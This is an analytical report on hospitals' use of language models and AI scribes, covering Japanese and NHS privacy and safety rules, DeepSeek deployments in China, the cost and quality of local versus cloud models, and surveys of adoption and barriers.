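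The health ministry's guidelines on the safety management of medical information systems apply to hospitals, and companion guidelines from the communications and industry ministries apply to their suppliers. The guidelines are not statutes, but hospital administrators have had a legal duty to maintain cybersecurity since April 2023, and the health ministry treats the guidelines as the standard for meeting it.

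These guidelines allow a hospital to store records with an outside company if the hospital vets the company, sets out each party's responsibilities in writing, and confirms that the equipment holding the records is subject to Japanese law. Like the storage laws in Texas and Florida, the last condition leaves it unclear whether a model may process a prompt abroad without storing it. OpenAI, for example, offers storage in Japan but not processing there.

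Version 6.0 of the health ministry's guidelines, issued in May 2023, also tells hospitals not to rely only on a closed boundary. An attack on Handa Hospital, a small public hospital on the island of Shikoku, had shown the risk in October 2021. The attackers entered through the device that staff and suppliers used for remote access and encrypted the hospital's records, and normal service took about two months to return. LLENS would be exposed to a similar attack if someone got into Hokkaido's network, although its sealed workspace would limit what the model could do.

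Keio University's hospital in Tokyo follows the same guidelines and sends text from its records to Microsoft's cloud over a private connection. Hokkaido's restriction therefore seems to be the hospital's own policy, built into its network over many years. The policy may be about as hard to change as a legal ban, because the hospital would have to redesign its network, which is a larger job than signing a contract.

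### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

China has the largest published count of hospitals running a model under their own control. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and WeChat accounts of the country's 100 top-ranked hospitals. By late June 2025, 48 of them had announced 58 deployments of DeepSeek. The first came on February 10, less than four weeks after the model's release date as given in the review, and the total had reached 37 by March 10.

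Of the 58 deployments, 37 were "private", and one of those also used a cloud service. The other 21 announcements did not specify the type, so between 37 and 58 deployments were private, although "private" might include servers rented for a hospital's sole use. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* gives clearer examples from the top of the ranking. The PLA General Hospital, a military hospital in Beijing, requires data to stay on site and runs DeepSeek on Chinese-made Ascend processors. Peking Union Medical College Hospital runs the full 671-billion-parameter model locally.

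These figures show that a large hospital can install an open-weight model within weeks if its leaders want one. They do not measure how many staff use it, and smaller hospitals may have done much less.

The fast rollout also carried risks. Hospitals intended 35 of the 58 deployments to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment, both of which are riskier than redrafting a letter. Only 21 announcements mentioned any assessment before launch, and none described its methods. A hospital that keeps patient data on site still has to check whether the model's answers are right, and Bonn's table of errors suggests that checking matters most for diagnosis and treatment.

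### How much quality a hospital gives up

A hospital that runs AI in-house can use only open-weight models that fit its hardware. The gap in quality between these and cloud models depends heavily on model size, so it helps to look at small, medium and very large models separately.

Small models run on one or a few ordinary graphics cards. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on French-language records at Lausanne University Hospital, whose three graphics cards were too old for the number format that most current models use. The best models almost always found a planted fact in a long discharge letter, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model translated 20 letters into English without inventing anything. The models did badly on harder tasks. For finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy in discharge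 letters, the best F1 score, which combines recall and precision on a scale of 0 to 100, was 35. Clinicians were not satisfied with any model's suggestions for diagnosis and treatment.

The Lausanne study tested small models without worked examples or extra training, and did not compare them with a cloud model, which might also have failed some of the tasks. It is good evidence that a hospital should not expect much from a small model used this way, but weak evidence of how much better a cloud model would do.

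Three studies compared open-weight and cloud models on the same clinical text. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 46 models identified which of 29 conditions appeared in 380 notes from the US National Institutes of Health and the Boston hospital whose records make up the MIMIC database. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell how recent any bleeding was from 100 head-scan reports from Emory University in Atlanta. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognize phrases such as "no evidence of fracture" in 1,200 reports from a Taiwanese hospital group.

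| Study | Open-weight model | F1 | Cloud model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 63.4 | GPT-4o | 70.7 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 72.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.2 |
| Mansuri and colleagues | Gemma 3, 12 billion, untrained | 66.7 | GPT-4o | 85.0 |
| Mansuri and colleagues | The same model after training | 84.5 | GPT-4o | 85.0 |
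| Weng and colleagues | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 95.7 | GPT-5.3 Chat | 97.4 |

In the first study, open models with about 70 billion parameters matched the commercial ones. Llama 3.3 found more of the conditions that were present than GPT-4o did (75.6% compared with 64.4%), but was more often wrong when it reported one. The 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better, scoring 71.5. Scores fell quickly below about 10 billion parameters.

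Training can close the gap for a narrow task. Mansuri and colleagues had GPT-4o label 2,000 real, de-identified reports and trained the small model on those labels in under two hours. Training it on reports that GPT-4o generated did not improve it. A hospital that copies the successful method must still either send de-identified reports to a cloud model once or find doctors with time to label them. Doctors' labels may be the better choice. In Weng and colleagues' study, much smaller and older language models trained on 4,200 hand-labeled reports scored 98.2 to 98.5, above GPT-5.3 Chat.

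Training suits a hospital that wants the same fact from thousands of similar reports. It is much less practical for a general assistant, because nobody can label examples of every question a doctor might ask.

Which local model a hospital chooses can matter more than whether it uses a local or a cloud model. Prucker, Bressem and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Structured Lymphoma Progression Reports from Cross-sectional Imaging*, ran two of Meta's Llama models on a server at a Munich hospital. Both extracted the sites of disease almost perfectly, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 identified the cancer's stage correctly 60% of the time and the newer Llama 4 Scout 85%. On questions about the records of 183 Finnish patients, *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports 91.1% accuracy for a model of only 4 billion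 parameters and 50.4% for a different model of 7 billion. A hospital that runs its own model therefore has to test several candidates on its own notes, and test again when better ones appear.

The evidence for the very largest open models comes mostly from examinations. Kimi K2.6 scored 480 points in Hokkaido, while the best cloud models on the public leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 493. The gap is small, but passing an examination is easier than summarizing a messy chart, and some questions may have appeared in the models' training data. There seems to be no published comparison of a trillion-parameter open model with the strongest cloud models on real hospital notes. None of the studies tested the Claude Fable models at the center of the 2026 retention dispute.

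Running the model locally therefore seems to lose little quality when extracting facts, provided the hospital can run a model of about 70 billion parameters or train a smaller one. The loss is probably larger for reasoning over a whole chart, but nobody has measured it properly.

### What it costs

Hardware limits which models a hospital can run and how fast they run. The MIMIC summarization benchmark ran several open models on one processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which scored best overall when the task was to stay close to the note's wording, took 22 seconds per note. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did not fit comfortably in memory and took 691 seconds, compared with 23 seconds on a cloud platform. A hospital therefore needs more than a single processor of this kind to run the models that match GPT-4o on the NIH test.

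The benchmark lists local models as "free", which leaves out the cost of the hardware. Mansuri and colleagues include it. Assuming an $8,000 graphics card that lasts three years and runs 4,000 hours a year, they calculate a cost of $0.00016 per report, compared with $0.0024 for GPT-4o. On that basis, they estimate that local processing pays for itself at about 900 reports a year.

That estimate is much too favorable for a hospital that has to buy the card. The local price holds only if the card is busy for all 4,000 hours, which at the assumed speed means 18 million reports a year. A hospital that bought the card for this task alone would need to process about 1.1 million reports a year for the savings to cover the purchase. The estimate is reasonable for a hospital that already owns a card with time to spare.

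Summarizing a note with GPT-4o cost $0.015 in the MIMIC benchmark, where notes averaged about 1,600 words. The $8,000 card costs about $2,670 a year over three years, and running it constantly would add about $370 a year for electricity at Mansuri and colleagues' price of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour.

| Notes summarized in a year | GPT-4o | One card in-house |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | $600 | about $3,000 |
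| 200,000 | $3,000 | about $3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $15,000 | about $3,000 |

At 22 seconds per note, one card could process a million notes in about 6,200 hours, so the last row of the table is just possible. The table leaves out the cost of the rest of the server, a spare, and the people who maintain it. Even a tenth of an engineer's time would probably cost more than the card. A real discharge summary also draws on several notes, which would raise the cloud bill and slow the local machine.

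Computing for this kind of work costs little in the cloud or in-house, so its price is unlikely to decide which one a hospital chooses. Whether the hospital has staff who can run the system safely matters more.

At Duke, searching the last 30 days of a patient's chart cost a median of $0.13, and searching the full history cost $1.51. A hospital that ran 1,000 such searches a day would pay roughly $47,000 a year at the lower price and $550,000 at the higher one. Neither Bonn nor Hokkaido has published what its server cost. Electricity adds little, since Hokkaido's eight processors drew 2.3 kilowatts under load, or about $2,500 a year at the same US price. Over three years, a server and its staff would have to cost less than about $140,000 to be cheaper than the 30-day searches, which seems unlikely for a machine of this class. If most searches covered the full history, the limit would be about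 $1.65 million.

Capacity may be a tighter limit than money. Hokkaido's server took 41.6 seconds to process a prompt of about 246,000 tokens before it started to answer. At that rate, the median task for most of Duke's users, 0.39 million tokens, would take a little over a minute to process, and 1,000 such tasks a day would take about 18 hours. Clinicians ask most of their questions during working hours, so long queues would form. The server could save time by reusing text it had already processed, which Hokkaido's team deliberately excluded from this measurement. Otherwise the hospital would have to buy more servers, use a smaller model or limit how far back a search can go, as Duke did to save money. Unlike a cloud customer, a hospital with one server can't buy extra capacity for a busy morning and has to wait for the next budget.

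## England: national guidance and local decisions on AI note-taking

Bonn and Hokkaido keep patient text on site, but the National Health Service (NHS) in England is adopting AI scribes, which usually process the recorded consultation on the supplier's or a cloud company's servers. According to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, the service's planning framework directs NHS organizations to deploy scribes "at pace". The same page cites a study sponsored by NHS England in which clinicians using scribes spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients and appointments were 8.2% shorter.

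NHS England, the national body that runs the health service, doesn't approve AI scribes. Each hospital trust and general practice must satisfy itself that its chosen product is safe and lawful. A trust may have thousands of staff and its own legal department, while a practice may have four doctors and a manager.

### What a practice or hospital has to complete

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) first appeared on April 27, 2025, and reached its third version on July 29, 2026. It warns of risks both in models that an outside company hosts and in those that a hospital runs itself. The main requirements are these:

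| Requirement | Who completes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | Practice or hospital | Risks to patients' data |
| DCB0160 | Practice or hospital | A safety case, a log of hazards and a plan for monitoring errors |
| DCB0129 | Supplier | Evidence that the product is clinically safe |
| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria | Supplier | The NHS's standard checks on health software |
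| Data Security and Protection Toolkit, and Cyber Essentials | Both | Data security and basic protection against cyberattacks |
| Medical device registration | Supplier, where the law requires it | The buyer must check this independently |

The practice or hospital also signs a data processing agreement with the supplier and trains its staff. It can run a pilot for up to four months, but the pilot must meet the same standards.

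Only part of this work concerns privacy, and NHS England has made that part easier. Its March 2026 information governance guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, includes templates for the impact assessment and the processing agreement. Example safety cases and hazard logs were still to come as of May 2026, more than a year after the first guidance.

The safety standard is harder for a small practice to meet. SSLMCs, the local medical committees that represent general practitioners (GPs) in Surrey and Sussex, advise that a registered professional trained in DCB0160 must oversee each deployment as clinical safety officer. The committees consider it unrealistic for every practice to appoint one. Practitioner-level training costs £475 and places are limited, so they suggest that the integrated care board, the regional body that plans and funds NHS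 services, should pay one GP to do the job for many practices.

NHS England also tells organizations to get assurance from their board before a pilot or purchase. But the Surrey and Sussex committees report that many boards can't yet provide this consistently. A practice in such an area may still go ahead, but it has to establish compliance on its own.

### Who is liable

In June 2025 NHS England wrote that the local trust, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable for using an AI scribe that did not meet its standards. Meeting the standards doesn't remove the risk. NHS England describes liability for AI tools as largely uncharted, with little case law. A trust or practice cannot delegate its duty of care to patients, so it may face a negligence claim if the supplier has too little cover or hasn't accepted responsibility. It could then try to recover the money from the supplier.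 NHS England advises organizations to settle these questions in the contract, including who is responsible for note templates that the hospital wrote itself.

GP partners usually own their practices, so for them part of this risk is personal.

### The warning of June 2025 and the supplier list

On June 9, 2025, six weeks after the first guidance, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned in a letter that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reported that the letter told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with their suppliers. Price-Forbes named four risks: clinical safety, data protection breaches, financial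 exposure and the fragmentation of the NHS's digital strategy.

Practices could not easily tell which suppliers complied. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026) warns that many companies approaching GPs had not shown they met the core requirements. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of the AI scribes on sale to UK clinicians in November 2025, notes that clinicians lack support for checking suppliers' claims about regulation and data governance.

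NHS England responded by setting up a registry of AI note-taking suppliers. It invited applications in October 2025 and opened the registry on January 16, 2026, with 19 suppliers, according to its announcement *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). Applications reopened on February 3 and remain open. By October 8 the registry had 30 entries, including Microsoft Dragon, Heidi Health and Tortus.

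Suppliers on NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that they have supplied the required evidence. It endorses none of them and leaves all assurance and decisions to the local organization. A practice can read a supplier's documents on the registry instead of asking for them, but it still has to assess them and complete its own.

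Regions are starting to make some of these decisions. *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reported in July that NHS England's Midlands region had selected Heidi as its sole supplier of scribes. A region can share the work of checking a product across many hospitals, although each hospital remains responsible for how it uses the scribe.

### When a scribe is a medical device

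The June 2025 notice required any scribe that summarizes consultations to be registered as at least a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, which needs no outside certification. At first, the registry had the same requirement.

On July 29, 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, published its own position in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under that position, a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarize a conversation, draft letters, or suggest codes for conditions that someone mentioned aloud, with a clinician reviewing the result. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests by itself. A plain summarizing tool also becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis", even if the maker adds a disclaimer.

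In *AVT* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve describes this as a clarification of existing law. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* calls it a departure from earlier NHS guidance. Both descriptions can be right, because NHS England had been asking for more than the regulator now says the law requires. For about 13 months, a practice that turned down an unregistered summarizing tool was following an NHS rule, which it could easily have mistaken for medical device law.

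NHS England's guidance and the MHRA's still don't quite agree. The third version of NHS England's guidance was published on the same day as the MHRA's, but its appendix still states that summarizing with generative AI would probably make a product a medical device. A practice should follow the MHRA on this point because it enforces the device rules.

Critics of the MHRA's position worry about accuracy. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates object to leaving clinicians to judge products they aren't trained to assess. Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes making these errors. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body announced an investigation of scribes in hospitals on August 6 and expects to report in summer 2027.

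### Recording a patient

When a company's software records a consultation, both the UK GDPR (Britain's version of the EU regulation) and the common law duty of confidentiality apply. Under the duty of confidentiality, a doctor normally needs the patient's consent to share what the patient has said, though consent can be implied.

NHS England's information governance guidance, which the data protection regulator and the National Data Guardian reviewed, covers both the UK GDPR and the common law. Under the UK GDPR, the practice can rely on its public task and on the same health care exception as a German hospital, without asking for explicit consent. Under the common law, it can rely on implied consent, which depends on what a patient would reasonably expect. Patients don't yet expect AI note-taking, so the clinician has to tell them about it at the start of the session. NHS England adds that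 this step may become unnecessary for patients who already know the technology.

A patient can refuse AI note-taking, and in practice the clinician then has to switch the scribe off and take notes by hand. This is because the practice cannot override dissent under the common law, even though the UK GDPR in principle allows it to override an objection if it has compelling grounds.

A patient might accept the scribe, then ten minutes later start to describe a partner's violence and ask the doctor to turn it off. The doctor must then stop using it immediately. The refusal does not apply to the first ten minutes, but the patient can separately object to the company continuing to store that part of the recording. If the partner's name came up before the recording stopped, the doctor can leave it out of the note, but the name stays in the recording until someone deletes it.

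The practice may delete the recording and transcript once the clinician has approved the summary, or keep them longer to check the tool's accuracy. NHS England's suggested wording for patients commits the practice to deleting them after the clinician's check, so a practice that keeps recordings for audit would have to change that wording. Patients can ask for copies of any recording or transcript the practice still holds.

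The practice should be the data controller and the supplier its processor. If the supplier decides for itself how to use the data, it may become a joint controller. Practices have to make sure that the supplier uses patients' data only for their care. Implied consent covers the patient's own care, and this guidance does not cover training new AI products.

*NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (Digital Health, 2026) describes a public dialogue in which patients asked for rules similar to these. Participants wanted clinicians to tell them about scribes and let them opt out, especially in sensitive consultations. But they also wanted national oversight of data security, training and accuracy, which a self-certified list doesn't provide.

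### What GPs use and what worries them

The best evidence on GPs' use of AI comes from *How are GPs using AI?* (2025), which the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, produced with the Royal College of General Practitioners. The report draws on online focus groups and on questions about AI in the college's annual survey, which 2,108 GPs across the UK answered in the summer of 2025.

Of those GPs, 598 (28%) used AI tools in clinical practice, and in England 31% did. Among users who described their tasks, 57% used AI for notes and documentation and 28% for clinical decisions. In a separate survey, summarized in Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), a similar share of GPs used generative AI specifically, and 95% of respondents reported no formal training.

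In the Nuffield Trust survey, 13% of all respondents used only AI tools from their practice, 11% used only tools they had obtained independently, and 4% used both. So a little over half of the GPs who used AI had obtained at least some of their tools themselves. Not all of these tools were unsafe or unapproved, and some GPs may have used them without patient data. But NHS England's guidance does not cover tools that staff use outside their organization's supervision, and a GP who uses one to record patients may not have an impact assessment or a processing agreement in place.

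The researchers asked everyone about their concerns:

| Concern | GPs not using AI | Users of practice tools | Users of their own tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional liability | 89% | 80% | 80% |
| Lack of regulatory oversight | 88% | 78% | 74% |
| Clinical errors | 83% | 69% | 70% |
| Patient privacy and data security | 82% | 69% | 69% |

Privacy was the least common concern, or tied for it, in every group, though not by much. Most GPs worried about everything on the list, so the table is a poor guide to which concern stops people from using AI. About seven in ten users worried about privacy but still used AI. Non-users worried more about all four concerns, which could be because worry keeps GPs from using AI or because using it makes them less worried.

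The researchers name regulation, liability and the lack of national guidance as significant barriers. England already had guidance on AI scribes by then, but little for GPs on other kinds of AI.

### What local differences can show

Focus group participants suggested that some integrated care boards banned all use of AI while others encouraged safe use and pilots. The RCGP press release *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* calls the result a "postcode lottery".

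These are GPs' accounts of their boards' policies, and GPs may not have known the exact terms. The study took place in the months after NHS England had told boards and practices to stop dealing with suppliers that didn't comply. If a board passed this on, or advised practices to wait for national guidance, GPs could easily have taken that as a ban on AI. Even a real ban might have had little to do with privacy, since data protection was only one of the four risks in the letter.

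Comparing GPs' use of AI under boards that forbade it and boards that encouraged it could help show the effect of local policy, because all the boards work under the same national law. The published findings do not include this comparison, and the sample is too small to compare boards one by one. England had 42 boards in 2025, so even if every GP in the survey had worked in England, there would be only about 50 respondents per board. A usage rate of 28% would then have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Grouping the boards by policy would make the samples large enough, but differences in use might not be due to policy, because boards that encourage AI may also have richer practices, better record systems and more enthusiastic doctors.

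In the survey, 31% of GPs in England used AI, compared with 20% in Scotland and 9% in Northern Ireland. The UK GDPR applies throughout the United Kingdom, so data protection law alone can't explain the gap. The nations differ in how they fund and organize care, and Northern Ireland follows the EU's medical device rules, so the survey can't isolate the effect of any one policy.

AI use was also higher among GPs in more affluent areas (35%) than in more deprived ones (27%). In particular, GPs in more deprived areas were less likely to have tools from their practice. This could be because the safety and privacy paperwork is hardest for overstretched practices, or because those practices can't afford the software.

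A better test of how board policy affects the use of scribes may now be possible. According to Chueng's slides, *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care*, all boards must support GP practices in deploying scribes in the financial year that began in April 2026. Any board that had forbidden scribes must therefore change its policy more than boards that already encouraged them. If the college repeats its questions and records each GP's board, researchers could compare the change in use between the two groups. They should count tools provided by practices separately from tools GPs obtained themselves, because a ban may reduce use of the first and increase use of the second. Suppliers' records of active users at each practice would provide a larger sample, but only for tools that practices had bought.

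## What hospitals have adopted and what they say holds them back

AI adoption varies widely among American hospitals, mostly with who owns the hospital, which record system it uses and whether it belongs to a larger group. HIPAA applies in much the same way to almost all of them, so it is probably not the main obstacle to adoption, though its paperwork may hold back some small hospitals.

### AI scribes in hospitals that use Epic

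Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, estimated how many hospitals with Epic's record system had adopted an AI scribe by June 2025. Of the 6,561 hospitals enrolled in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, they identified 2,784 (42.4%) as Epic users. Epic's marketplace for other companies' software listed 12 scribes at the time. With Epic's permission, the researchers obtained data on which health systems had installed or were installing at least one of these, and they counted every hospital in such a system as an adopter. By this measure, 1,744 Epic hospitals (62.6%) had adopted a scribe. DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor made up more than 80% of the installations.

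This method can overcount or undercount adoption. It counts a hospital as using a scribe even when its parent group uses one only in a few clinics elsewhere, and it misses any scribe that a hospital built itself or bought outside the marketplace.

Yang and Graetz then estimated adoption rates for different kinds of hospital, adjusting for the other characteristics they had measured:

| Characteristic | Lower adoption | Higher adoption |
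|---|---|---|
| Ownership | For-profit 28.8%, government 45.0% | Nonprofit 70.2% |
| Region | Midwest 54.9% | South 69.5% |
| Patient volume per employee | Lowest quarter 61.7% | Highest quarter 73.1% |
| Location | Outside metropolitan areas 54.3% | Metropolitan 64.7% |
| Operating margin | Lowest quarter 58.0% | Highest quarter 67.6% |

Teaching hospitals were no more likely than others to have a scribe.

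Ownership made by far the largest difference. The other characteristics do little to explain it, since the unadjusted rates are also about 70% for nonprofit and 29% for for-profit hospitals. HIPAA does not distinguish between the two, so timing is a likelier explanation. In a 2024 national survey analyzed in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals used generative AI built into their record system, but another 51.4% planned to within a year. A few companies also own many of the for-profit hospitals, so one company's decision to wait can change the national figure.

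Yang and Graetz suggest, reasonably, that cost may hold back hospitals with low margins. But a hospital that loses money probably also has fewer lawyers and security staff, so the same privacy paperwork may be harder for it to handle. Their data cannot separate the effects of cost and paperwork. The South's high adoption rate is weak evidence that state storage laws matter little for scribes, because Florida's law was already in force.

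### Generative AI in US hospitals as a whole

The broadest figures come from the American Hospital Association, a trade body that surveys hospitals about their computing every year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses answers from 2,203 acute care hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. After weighting to represent the country's nonfederal hospitals, 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 73% used an AI scribe.

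The share of hospitals using generative AI built into the record system nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure counted only built-in generative AI. In 2024 another 24.7% of hospitals planned to start within a year, which would have brought the total to about 56%, so hospitals as a group slightly exceeded their plans. This suggests that privacy reviews stopped few projects that hospital leaders already supported, but it is not evidence about projects that nobody proposed.

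The 73% for scribes is higher than Yang and Graetz's rate for Epic hospitals, even though Epic hospitals are generally ahead of the rest. The survey ran later and covered only acute care, whereas Medicare's list also includes psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. About 45% of hospitals did not answer, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. A hospital could also count a pilot in one clinic. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 43 large nonprofit health systems in autumn 2024. All 43 had at least started work on a scribe, but only six had deployed one fully.

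The national survey supports the view that for-profit hospitals adopted generative AI late but were not prevented from using it. After adjustment for other characteristics, for-profit hospitals in 2025 were about as likely as government hospitals to use generative AI, and nonprofit hospitals were only about five percentage points more likely. For-profit hospitals that used generative AI were also 34 percentage points more likely than government hospitals to have developed some of it themselves, and such tools would not appear in Epic's marketplace. However, these for-profit hospitals used AI for fewer purposes.

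The strongest predictors of using generative AI were having Epic as the record vendor, which added 20 points, and belonging to a hospital group, which added 16. Both plausibly make the privacy work easier as well as the technical work, because a group can negotiate one contract for many hospitals and a vendor that holds the records already has a BAA with the hospital.

Many hospitals have started using AI before settling their own rules for it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* summarizes a 2025 survey of 233 US health systems, in which 88% used AI internally but only 17% had mature governance and a fully formed AI strategy.

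### What the 81% of physicians counts

The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. According to the association's full report, the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), that figure combines two groups of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question: 72% who picked at least one of 17 listed uses, and 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. The second group counts as "awareness or use", so 72% is the better figure for use. It was 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, though the list of uses has grown since.

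The most common use, reported by 39% of respondents, was summarizing medical research and standards of care, which needs no patient data. The uses closest to the subject of clinical records were less common:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summarizing charts | 12% | 28% |
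| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |

A physician could pick several of these, so the share who use AI on patient records is at least 30% but could be much higher. Only 24% of those surveyed worked in hospitals, and 38% were in group practices. The question also did not distinguish employer-approved tools from those physicians had found themselves.

### Europe counts countries

There seems to be no European equivalent of the American hospital figures. The nearest is a survey of governments by the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO), whose region has 53 countries, 27 of them in the EU. *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (WHO/Europe, 2025) reports answers from 50 of the 53. AI-assisted diagnostics were in use in 32 countries (64%), and 25 had chatbots for patients. Among the EU members, the shares were 74% for diagnostics and 63% for chatbots, according to *Artificial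 intelligence is reshaping health systems*, a summary by the United Nations' information center for Western Europe (UNRIC). The data date from June 2024 to March 2025.

A country presumably counts if some of its hospitals use such a tool, so the figure could be 74% of countries even if only a small share of hospitals use one. Neither category is a good measure of AI use on clinical notes, because most diagnostic AI analyses images and a patient chatbot may never process a record. The survey of British GPs, in which 28% used AI tools in clinical practice, is closer to the American physician survey, but it covers general practice, not hospitals. These figures therefore can't show that Europe's stricter rules have led to lower use of language models in hospitals.

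### The obstacles that institutions name

The main national survey of American hospitals, the American Hospital Association's 2026 questionnaire (American Hospital Association, 2026), asks in detail about the types of AI they use, its evaluation and who is accountable for it, but not about why they don't use more. It does ask hospitals with no electronic record system what has prevented them from installing one, and the possible answers include "Concerns about security or liability for privacy breaches". The evidence on obstacles to AI therefore comes from smaller surveys.

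Poon and colleagues asked all 67 members of the Scottsdale Institute, a collaborative of nonprofit health systems, to rank six obstacles to developing or deploying AI. Half of the respondents were chief medical, health or clinical information officers. Of the 43 systems that responded, 77% ranked immature tools first or second, 47% ranked financial concerns that high, and 40% ranked regulatory or compliance uncertainty that high. Few chose low use by clinicians (17%), lack of expertise or technology (14%) or lack of support from leaders (7%).

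*Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (Idnay, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked specifically about generative AI and received full answers from 36 American research institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health, 21 of which also answered for an affiliated hospital. Respondents rated the importance of several possible roadblocks from 1 to 5. Regulatory compliance had the highest average, 4.2, but the differences between the ratings were small enough that they could be due to chance. In a separate question about integrating generative AI with existing systems, 72% named technical architecture and deployment as a challenge.

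In WHO's survey, 43 of the 50 governments (86%) named legal uncertainty as a barrier and 39 (78%) named cost, so governments could evidently name more than one. Legal uncertainty was the barrier they named most often, but UN News (2025) reported that 43 countries called it their "top barrier", which sounds as if each had ranked it first.

Hospital staff rank the barriers in yet another order. In *Healthcare professionals show high AI enthusiasm but limited knowledge*, a survey that discusses its results in light of the EU's AI Act, 62.8% of respondents said that leaders at their own institution lacked knowledge of AI, 57.4% cited problems with integration, 54.1% cited cost and 50.0% cited regulatory concerns.

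| Survey | Who answered | Form of the answer | Leading obstacle | Law or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poon and colleagues | 43 US health systems | Ranked six obstacles | Immature tools, 77% in top two | 40% in top two |
| Idnay and colleagues | 36 US research institutions | Rated each from 1 to 5 | Regulatory compliance, 4.2 | 4.2 |
| WHO/Europe | 50 governments | Named any that applied | Legal uncertainty, 86% | 86% |
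| *Healthcare professionals show high AI enthusiasm but limited knowledge* | Hospital and other health care staff | Named any that applied | Leaders' lack of knowledge, 62.8% | 50.0% |

### Why the rankings differ

The gap between 40% and 86% comes partly from how the question was asked. In Poon and colleagues' survey, each health system could name only two barriers, so one that chose immature tools had only one choice left. A system that was very worried about regulation, but slightly more worried about quality and cost, would not be counted in the 40%. Governments were not limited to two barriers.

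Survey respondents also see different problems depending on their jobs. A health ministry writes rules and buys few products, so it notices gaps in the law, while a chief medical information officer tests products every month and notices when they fail. Idnay and colleagues surveyed leaders of research programs, who have to satisfy ethics boards and funders as well as hospital lawyers.

Some of the difference is probably real. European hospitals had to prepare for the AI Act while already following the GDPR and the rules on medical devices, and national laws such as Germany's section 393 add further requirements. Most of the systems in Poon and colleagues' survey had revenues above $1 billion a year, so they could afford lawyers and probably already had BAAs with the main cloud companies. Timing explains little of the difference, because the surveys of governments and of American health systems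 overlapped in time.

"Legal uncertainty" in Europe also seems to be largely about liability. WHO explains the finding in terms of who is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake, and only four of the 50 countries had liability standards for AI in health. According to ICT&health's *Only 8% of WHO Europe states have health AI strategies* (2025), 92% of countries thought clear liability rules would help adoption and 90% wanted guidance on transparency and explainability. A hospital could meet every GDPR condition for sending a note to a cloud model and still not know who is liable if the summary omits an allergy. The published figures do not show how many governments were also concerned about data protection.

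Asked to rank seven regulatory actions that would make them trust and adopt AI, American physicians similarly put clear liability frameworks first on average. New requirements for patient consent and for telling patients about AI came last.

### When privacy is the stated reason

The survey by Poon and colleagues offered six obstacles to choose from, and privacy was not among them. A health system held back by HIPAA would have had to choose "regulatory uncertainty", the same option as one worried about medical device approval or state AI laws. The survey is therefore fair evidence that regulation as a whole was not American hospitals' leading complaint in 2024, but it cannot show that privacy matters little to them.

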